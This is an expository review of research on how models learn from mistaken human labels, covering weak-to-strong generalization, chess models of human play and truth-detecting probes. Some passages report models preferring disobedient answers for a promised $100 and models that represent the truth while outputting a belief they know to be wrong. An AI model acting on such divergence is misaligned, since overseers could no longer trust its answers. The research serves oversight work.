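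Pierson and colleagues studied differences in average pain between racial and socioeconomic groups whose knees scored the same on a given measure of severity. Such a difference could arise if the measure misses a cause of pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes their network as built specifically to remedy health disparities, whereas most earlier researchers had worried about algorithms that make them worse.

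Changing the target does not remove human judgement from the data. Patients may describe the same pain differently, and if something visible in the X-ray correlates with how they describe it, the network can learn that too. The network was also trained to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so its training still relied partly on their judgement. But the patient, like the forester who cuts a tree open, has evidence that someone looking at a picture lacks.

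### Learning who wrote the question

A model can also improve its predictions by learning about the people who made its data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three collections of language questions written by crowdworkers. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with and without a code identifying each question's writer. The code should not help a model that simply answers the question, but it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the third set rose by 1.7 points, but that could have been chance.

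BERT could often recognise prolific writers from their questions alone, and it did worse on questions by writers it had not seen in training. For OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five small groups of writers in turn, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. When they moved a few of a prolific writer's questions into the training set, accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the drop was not simply due to harder questions.

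These labels were not necessarily wrong, but the model used information about the people who wrote the examples as soon as it helped, as Yudkowsky's strawberry example predicts. The effect nearly disappeared on MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 people, compared with 5,457 from 84 people for OpenBookQA. Recruiting more writers makes any one person's habits less useful to the model, but it would not help with habits that all the writers share.

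### A strong student and a weak supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied the question in large language models. Its first author, Collin Burns, also proposed the short list of hard questions. The OpenAI team wanted an analogy for people supervising models that are smarter than they are. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They then tested the larger model, the student, against the correct answers.

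"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compares the student with its supervisor and with the same large model trained on correct labels. In one ImageNet experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 56.6%. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or about 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the model trained on correct labels.

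Students from the GPT-4 family outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but they sometimes recovered over 40% when the two models were closer in size. They did worst as *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two responses a person will prefer, usually recovering only about 10%.

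The students still copied some of the mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect student would agree with it on only those 70, so a student that agrees on 80 must have copied at least 10 of the 30 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, on every kind of task, the student's agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

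When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. Finding that peak requires correct labels, which engineers would not have in practice. The pattern resembles the window Wentworth hoped for between too few noisy labels and too many.

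Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although training rewarded copying and the larger students had more capacity for it. On ImageNet, large networks reproduced more of the wrong labels than small ones did. The two results are compatible if copying depends on how easily a model can learn the mistakes. The ImageNet networks trained on a huge number of labels from the same process that produced the mistakes. The language models saw relatively few labels, and their pretraining had done little to reward learning the quirks of a smaller model.

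Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce copying by changing the loss. Their *confidence loss* trains the student to match a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the label. For the largest students, the student's own answer eventually counted three times as much as the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method helps when the student already leans towards the right answer, but it would also strengthen a popular misconception if the student leaned towards one.

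Fine-tuning on weak labels, some of which were wrong, also made the right answer easier to find inside the student model, even where the model gave the wrong one. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers to read the right answer from the student's activations. These classifiers reached an average accuracy of 72% on the original model and 78% after it had learned from the weak labels, which was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers.

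### Same accuracy, different mistakes

The most useful experiments for Gao's argument are in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues kept the number of mistakes fixed and varied their type.

Researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of some science questions, which are long lists of numbers, one for each question. The supervisor received only the first part of each list. The student learned from the supervisor's labels but received the whole list, so it could always reproduce the supervisor's rule, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

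The final experiment combined systematic and random mistakes by randomly reversing some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the reversals. It had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as one would expect from the arithmetic of voting.

They also made copying as easy as possible for a full language model by adding a sentence to each question that revealed the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% without the sentence. With the confidence loss, it recovered about 5%, compared with around 80%. This is an extreme case, but the supervisor's mistakes were the same as before and had only become trivial for the student to predict.

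### Why disagreement helps

Theorists have since tried to explain when a student can beat its supervisor. One inequality, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) attributes to Charikar and colleagues, states that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

The *misfit* is the distance between the student's final answers and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a correction term. Geometry helps explain why this works. The rules the student can learn are like a region on a map, with no dents in its boundary. The true concept lies inside the region, and the supervisor's labels are a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the labels. That point is closer to the truth than the labels are, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the minimum improvement.

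If the student can represent the supervisor's rule exactly, the labels lie inside the region. The nearest point to the labels is then the labels themselves, so the misfit is zero and the inequality guarantees no improvement. A model that can represent the human rule for trees would be in this position if it trained on enough of the labels. The 2025 paper criticises the earlier analyses for assuming that the student can represent the truth without explaining why a larger student is usually necessary.

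Several other explanations also depend on the student having an advantage of its own. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can correct a supervisor that overfitted its own data, or can do better because it favours rules more suited to the task. In a third case, the student learns the easy features from the supervisor and draws on pretraining for the hard ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether differences in the two models' knowledge explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%. These advantages don't help where the student and the supervisor make the same mistake.

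Much of the theory also assumes that the data are otherwise clean. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers cases where both the supervisor and the unlabelled examples contain systematic biases, such as a link between the right answer and a person's demographic group. It proposes training the student on the supervisor's labels, then retraining it on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss without the retraining and found no improvement. The method assumes that the student's confident answers are right more often than its other answers. A student that had learned to call every good replica a tree would be confident about the replicas too, so retraining would preserve the mistake.

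More training is not necessarily better either. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance and recommends stopping training before the student fits the weak labels too closely, which agrees with the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a possible case of a student picking up its supervisor's weaknesses. A small expert model taught a stronger student mathematics. With the standard method, the student's score on difficult science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9. The paper attributes this drop to the expert's limitations, though a change of 0.4 points is weak evidence. A modified method raised the two scores to 56.5 and 27.0.

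### Correct labels and human mistakes

A model can make human-like mistakes even if the labels it was fine-tuned on don't contain them. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. In each of 69 combinations, they fine-tuned the model on examples where one response was clearly better and tested it on examples of a different kind.

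In one strong result, the model trained on Python problems chose the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. But in tests that separated following the instruction from things that usually go with it, the model often preferred responses that repeated human misconceptions. It also preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

Clymer and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a crude rule that always picks the response the original language model rates as more probable text. The fine-tuned model's choices matched the rule's on 70% of the test examples, but matched the correct answers on only 66%. Larger models did better when only the task's subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose misconceptions and other shortcuts.

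The researchers wrote many of the tests to make models fail, so the 66% does not estimate everyday accuracy. But it is relevant to the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator. Several rules fit the correct labels, and the model often learned one that favoured the kind of text people write. Clymer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, though they call their evidence weak. If they are right, removing mistakes from a small set of labels does not remove the influence of the much larger body of pretraining text.

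### From small models to people

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. Their student models had no particular training in predicting small models' mistakes, whereas a future model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. Predicting the labeller's answer could then be nearly as easy as reading it in the prompt. In the experiment that put the answer in the prompt, almost all of the improvement disappeared.

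The students had probably also seen similar questions with good answers during pretraining. The results may therefore not carry over to questions that only a superhuman model can solve, because nobody will have written down the answers. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this worry, because its student had learned from images without labels and still recovered about 42% of the gap.

The need for an answer key is harder to avoid. In chess, the rules determine whether a move wins, but most of the other keys come from people. If everyone shared a mistake, it would be in the key, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. Clymer and colleagues make the related point that a model could pass all of their tests by imitating good human judgement. Experiments like these can measure whether a model copies mistakes that better-informed people can spot, but not what it does with mistakes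 that nobody has spotted. They do suggest that it is most likely to copy the ones that are easy to predict.

Burns and colleagues propose a closer test, in which eight- or nine-year-old schoolchildren would label the data for the strongest available models. The labels would contain human mistakes, which a language model may already be good at predicting, and adults would still know the correct answers.

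## Models trained to predict people's choices

Chess already allows something like the schoolchildren test. People have played more than a billion games on one website, which records every move, and chess programs evaluate moves far better than any human player. Researchers can therefore compare a model's choice with both the move a person made and the move she should have made. In the terms of the tree example, h is how players at some level choose their moves, and c picks the best move, which is what the players are trying to find.

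### Matching human moves

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first tested how well strong chess programs predict people's moves. They used games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525 and a tenth of players are above 2000. They made nine test sets, one for each hundred-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and left out openings and any moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

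Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, picked the human's move 33% to 41% of the time. Websites often weaken Stockfish by limiting how far it looks ahead, which makes it easier to beat but doesn't make it play like a weak human. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted moves better than the weaker ones. Leela, a neural network program that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of moves, and each version did about equally well on players of every level.

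McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained the same kind of network as Leela's on human games. Their nine models, together called Maia, each learned from 12 million games in a single rating band. Each model best predicted the moves of players close to the level it was trained on, with peak accuracies from about 51% to 53%. The lowest accuracy for any Maia model on any of the nine bands was 46%, which matched Leela's best.

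This supports one premise of Gao's argument fairly directly. A model of how people choose moves predicts their choices better than a model of good chess does, even a superhuman one. The advantage is moderate because people often play the good move, which a strong program also predicts.

Maia also predicted bad moves better than Leela did, although both predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, and tested it on a set in which half the moves were blunders. It was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and the time left. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted whether more than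 a tenth of those players had blundered, and was right 76.9% of the time. Some positions reliably mislead people, as good replicas of trees do, but many blunders are still hard to predict.

Later models predict people's moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input. On the original test games, its accuracy averaged 53.25% across three skill groups, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia model. Its predictions also change more sensibly with rating. The probability it gave to the best move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which reached 57.1% accuracy on another set of games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Part of the gain came from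 showing the model the previous seven positions as well as the current one.

Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position, so no model will get close to predicting 100% of moves. Stronger players are somewhat easier to predict. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by players rated 2500 to 2800.

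Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, where it added over 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design produced both the best model of human moves they tested and a program that no human could beat. The main difference was whose moves the network learned to predict. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that the best explanation of the data is a fact about the environment, not the optimiser.

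His banana peel example also has a counterpart in chess. The time left on a player's clock affects which move she plays, though not which move is strongest. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes the clock into account. It correctly predicted players' moves 1.34 percentage points more often than Maia-3 overall, and 4.92 points more often when the player was nearly out of time. The two models differ in other ways, and Maia-3 had no training on the most hurried moves. But shuffling the clock readings removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points, so most of that advantage depended on the clock. The model had learned a cause of people's moves that has little to do with what they believe about chess.

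### The same mistake by another route

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a beginner at chess will leave her queen where her opponent can take it. She may not have noticed the threat, but that leaves open whether the model represents it.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied this question in Maia-2, whose rating setting can be changed without changing its weights or the position. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest setting and switches to the best move at higher ones. They trained probes to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, from the model's activations. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and for a typical fact the accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between settings. When Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will overlook a threat, the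 threat can usually still be read from its activations.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Jiao and colleagues also tested whether better moves could be recovered from the same activations. They retrained only the output layer, the final step that turns activations into a choice of move. They retrained it separately for each of 71 facts, using positions where that fact mattered. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0%.

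The new output layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on some other fact, so they had not simply become better at chess in general. Jiao and colleagues also tried amplifying Maia-2's internal features associated with the relevant fact, without retraining its weights. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings to 42.7%, whereas amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

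These results suggest that Maia-2 predicts a beginner's moves much as a model could predict the tree labeller's labels, by working out the right answer and then adding the person's mistakes. It represents the threat, but at a low skill setting it gives the threat less influence over the move.

Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 gets right at higher settings, so the 82.8% doesn't measure how much it represents in positions where it never finds the best move. All 172 facts can also be read off the current board without planning several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues had found earlier that a more demanding quantity, Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, was easier to read from Maia-2's activations at high settings than at low ones. Perhaps the model represents threats at every setting, but its estimate of who is winning changes. It was also trained on games by strong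 players, whose moves it could hardly have predicted without representing threats. A model trained only on beginners' games might represent less.

Jiao and colleagues also didn't study the beginners themselves. Some beginners may see the threat but misjudge how serious it is, which would be closer to what the model does. Still, anyone who used Maia-2 as a simulated pupil and inferred from its blunders what a real pupil doesn't know could easily be wrong.

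Another sign that Maia may work differently from people is that it picks a move in a single pass through its network, while human players search at least a little, trying out moves and replies before choosing. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, it matched 5 to 10 percentage points fewer human moves. Maia could still look ahead to some extent within its network, since networks can learn to do this, and Monroe and colleagues mention evidence that one of Leela's does.

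### Outplaying the people in the data

A model trained only to imitate people can also play chess better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on Lichess games whose players were all rated below a set limit. The models saw each game as a string of characters. They had no rules, picture of the board, or sign of which moves were good, though the text included the game's result. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

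The improvement depends on how the model picks a move from its probabilities. At a *temperature* of 1, it picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move, so a move with a probability of 10% comes up one time in ten. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves. At a temperature of one half, for example, the usual method squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Near zero, the model always picks the most likely move.

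Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. The other 60% might be spread evenly over six different mistakes, or they might all fall for the same trap.

| Temperature | Plays the best move if the mistakes are spread over six moves | Plays the best move if everyone who errs makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly imitates its teachers can't outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1, if every teacher is equally likely to have supplied each example. The model's play is then an average of theirs, so its average score can't exceed the best teacher's. At a temperature near zero, the model in effect picks the move its teachers collectively favor most in each position. This lets it outperform every teacher if their mistakes are different enough.

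In the experiments, most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's top move also rose, from 22.6% to 29.6%. One would expect this if weak players make reasonable moves for most of the game and then blunder in different ways at a critical moment.

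Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players up to 1500 did not improve in the same way because a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player with such mistakes. They support this by showing that moves in common positions are less varied in the data with higher rating limits. However, this measure covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. Varied moves also aren't quite the same as independent mistakes, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

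Maia's prediction in any position is also the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The best guess about what the next player will do is therefore the move that would win a vote among players, even though someone who always made that move would play unlike any of the voters. A model can get better at imitating people one move at a time and, when it plays its most likely moves, end up with a version of their judgement that has some individual errors removed.

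As with labels, voting removes only the mistakes that people don't share. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

### When most people are wrong

The majority can be wrong while a few people are right. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this situation using invented facts, which the model could not have seen in earlier training. They simulated writers who each believed some true and some false statements, generated paragraphs from these beliefs, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on the paragraphs.

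When 100 writers each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, voting let the model get over 80% right.

But if the 80 or so who don't know a fact shared a misconception about it, they would outvote the 20 who do. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. For two writers, a and b, they prove that a model can outperform both only if

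average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0.

Here rₐ and r_b measure how well each writer answers a question, gₐ and g_b are the chances that each of them wrote an answer in the data, and the average is over the test questions. In words, the writer who is better on a subject must tend to be the one who writes about it.

The imbalance may need to be large. If 5 botanists know that a plant is poisonous and 95 other people believe it is safe, each botanist has to write about it more than 19 times as often as each of the others for the true statement to be more common. In the experiments, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough writers and they wrote mainly about their own subjects.

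Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that none of the writers could answer alone. One writer might know who founded a town, and another where the founder was born. A larger language model trained on such facts answered 34% of these combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for shortcuts based on which names appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

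Combining what different people know moves a model along Gao's series of better-informed rules, but somebody must still have known each piece and written it down.

### Choices outside chess

Language models can predict some human decisions without special training for the task. Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, as matching 53.7% of the moves in the chess test where the original Maia matched 51.6%. GPT-3.5 had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves of each game, but the result is still striking because it wasn't built to play chess.

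Language models have done less well at predicting people's irrationality. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) found that they predict more rational choices than people actually make. Such a model might predict, for example, that somebody will choose a gamble over a certain amount because the gamble pays slightly more on average, when most people would prefer the certain amount.

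This is some evidence against a simple version of Gao's argument, in which a model that has read enough human writing should already have an accurate copy of human judgement. The training data may explain the difference from chess. The internet contains many complete records of chess games, including blunders. It probably contains far fewer records of which gambles people took, and a lot of advice about which ones they should take. Training would then give the model more practice at predicting the advice than the choices. The models in question date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may predict people better.

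Engineers can add the records of people's choices that a model's training data lacks. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on Psych-101, a large collection of data from psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts many of the participants' choices. The researchers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people think across very different tasks.

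*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour indicates that Centaur shares the mechanisms behind it. The paper accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well on its makers' benchmark of human behaviour, and that its internal representations seem to become more aligned with human behaviour during training.

The chess results support this doubt. Maia-2 can predict that a beginner will ignore a threat even when its own activations encode the threat, so a model can predict people's choices accurately without using the same process. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate weak players outplayed them, so a model trained by imitation can also become better than the people it imitates. A model might predict what people do, do it the way they do, or have an improved version of their judgement, and evidence for one of these is not enough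 to establish another.

Centaur's match with participants' choices is evidence that it can predict them, but it doesn't show how. Centaur might have learned something like the human process, or it might use what Llama already represents about the correct answer and add a correction for how people usually depart from it. In a memory experiment, for example, people forget words from a long list because they can no longer retrieve them. A language model with the whole list in its input could learn which words people tend to forget and leave those out of its answer, even though every word is still available to it.

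## Looking for truth inside language models

Researchers used probes to show that Maia-2 represents threats it predicts a beginner will ignore. Other researchers have trained probes to detect whether a statement is true. If such a probe works, the language model represents some difference between true and false statements, regardless of what it outputs about them. It is harder to show that the model represents truth rather than common belief.

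### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a *linear probe*, researchers run labelled statements through the model and record one layer's activations at the end of each statement. Without changing the model, they then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. One common method, logistic regression, picks the weights that minimise the log loss on the labels. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Either way, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

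Suppose nearly everyone is right about all the statements in the training set. A direction for truth and a direction for common belief then fit the labels equally well, and only misconceptions can show which one the probe has found:

| Statement | Correct answer | What most people would probably say |
|---|---|---|
| Oaks are trees | true | true |
| Bicycles are trees | false | false |
| Trees evolved only once | false | true |
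| Trees evolved many times | true | false |

A probe can have a high average score even if it detects common belief rather than truth. If 20 of 1,000 test statements concern misconceptions, a probe for common belief gets those 20 wrong and still scores 98%. Researchers therefore have to report results on the misconceptions separately. They also need to test misconceptions that the model represents as false, because a probe cannot find an answer that the model does not represent.

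### Contrast-consistent search

Labels written by people contain people's mistakes, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

They begin with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions. Their activations differ in an obvious way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training adjusts the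 probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + (min{p₊, p₋})².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a total loss of 0 + 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

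"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for their tendency to favour one answer. Logistic regression with correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. A CCS probe trained on one set of questions often did about as well on a very different set.

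Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the model would imitate them. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have represented one answer while giving another, but the prefix may have harmed its answers simply because it was unusual, since correctly answered questions had much the same effect.

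The question sets included questions about the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of short texts and the endings of stories. People rarely share misconceptions about these, so we can't tell from the 71.2% result whether CCS would identify the truth or the common belief when the two differ.

### Everything else that is consistent

The loss does not distinguish between them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve a loss of zero. For example, the rule "most people would answer yes" can set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 when most people would answer yes, and do the reverse when they would not. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The same is true of the rule "the question contains an even number of letters".

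The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to express most of these rules, and training may not find the ones it can express. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice. They also tested two standard methods that don't use consistency. One finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other sorts them into two clusters.

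One experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two standard methods all fell to 50% on the reviews themselves, the score for guessing. The two standard methods had mostly learned to detect which word was at the end, and so had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" followed each review, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed the same effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

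In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes. Each text ended with a claim that the review was positive or negative, and the probe may have detected only whether that word matched the one in Alice's sentence. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way, because the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the question being asked. It showed her sorting other texts by topic, correctly except when they were about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from those that answered correctly only in their random starting values. The two standard methods mostly gave the correct answer.

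CCS finds whichever consistent feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this to an assumption in the original method. The most prominent difference between the two versions of a question is the final "Yes" or "No". CCS removes that difference by subtracting the averages, then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

Further consistency rules might exclude bananas and sheds. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules would exclude other people's beliefs, which also tend to be consistent. They expect powerful models to represent a great many of these beliefs, because knowing what different political parties, cultures and famous people think helps predict text on the internet. Burns's idea of using a few hard questions to pick out the truth relies on a short list of candidates, which they therefore don't expect.

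### Models that err for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and their colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a particular wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. Because they controlled the models' errors, they could test probes against a known answer. They trained a separate copy of each of eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks.

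They then trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt. These examples stand for the cases in which people can check that a model is right. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name in the prompt. The rules "this answer is correct" and "the model is about to give this answer" both fit all the training examples, but they give different results for Bob.

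Mallen and colleagues score a probe by how often it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on average when tested against the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best of the transferred probes, logistic regression on pairs like those in CCS, scored 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap. When the questions did not get harder between training and testing, the best probe closed 89% of it. The results varied by task:

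| Task | Bob's rule | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | Look for words from a list of positive ones | 92% |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Check whether it is east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Look for words such as "not" in the second | 86% |
| Is this sum right? | Accept it only if the first digit is one too high | 81% |
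| Is this the answer to a science question? | Check whether it appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

The model's early layers contained little information about the answer. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer when Bob's name appeared, but some probes on later layers switched to whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested probes on the kind of example they were trained on and used the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. Researchers can apply this rule without knowing when the model is wrong.

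CCS closed 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended. Working without labels therefore didn't help here, although CCS rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers.

Probes trained on Bob's answers also did not simply follow the model's output when Alice's name appeared. The models seem to have represented both the correct answer and Bob's, whichever name was in the prompt. Joshi and colleagues found much the same in their small arithmetic models. Both findings support the hope that models represent the truth even while predicting people's mistakes.

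But the experimenters introduced the mistakes themselves. They trained every model on both correct and wrong answers, and used the names Alice and Bob to indicate which to give. When everyone shares a misconception, the training data has no correct answers to contrast with it and no name marking the wrong ones. Mallen and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which a model always uses a method that doesn't track truth, but the method gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. The human simulator in the SmartVault would behave this way.

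Before running the experiments, the researchers had considered what they called the Chameleon hypothesis. A model might have one central representation that is present in every context, and adjust its output from there to suit whoever is supposed to be speaking. That representation might be of the truth or of a typical writer's opinion. They thought it implausible that a model would carry a representation of Jennifer Aniston's knowledge into most contexts, because it has limited room. This somewhat weakens the worry about the beliefs of countless famous people. What most people think is a stronger rival to the truth, since representing it helps a model predict so much text.

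### Truth directions and their critics

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a more recent method that uses labels. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, a probe trained on ordinary statements broke down on statements containing the word "not". They also argue that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. They don't conclude from this that models lack beliefs, and a summary of their work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, calls several arguments for that conclusion misguided.

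*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) offers a plausible explanation for why probes have trouble with "not". "Paris is in France" is true, and Paris and France are also closely associated. A probe trained on statements like this could learn to detect the association, and would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true too.

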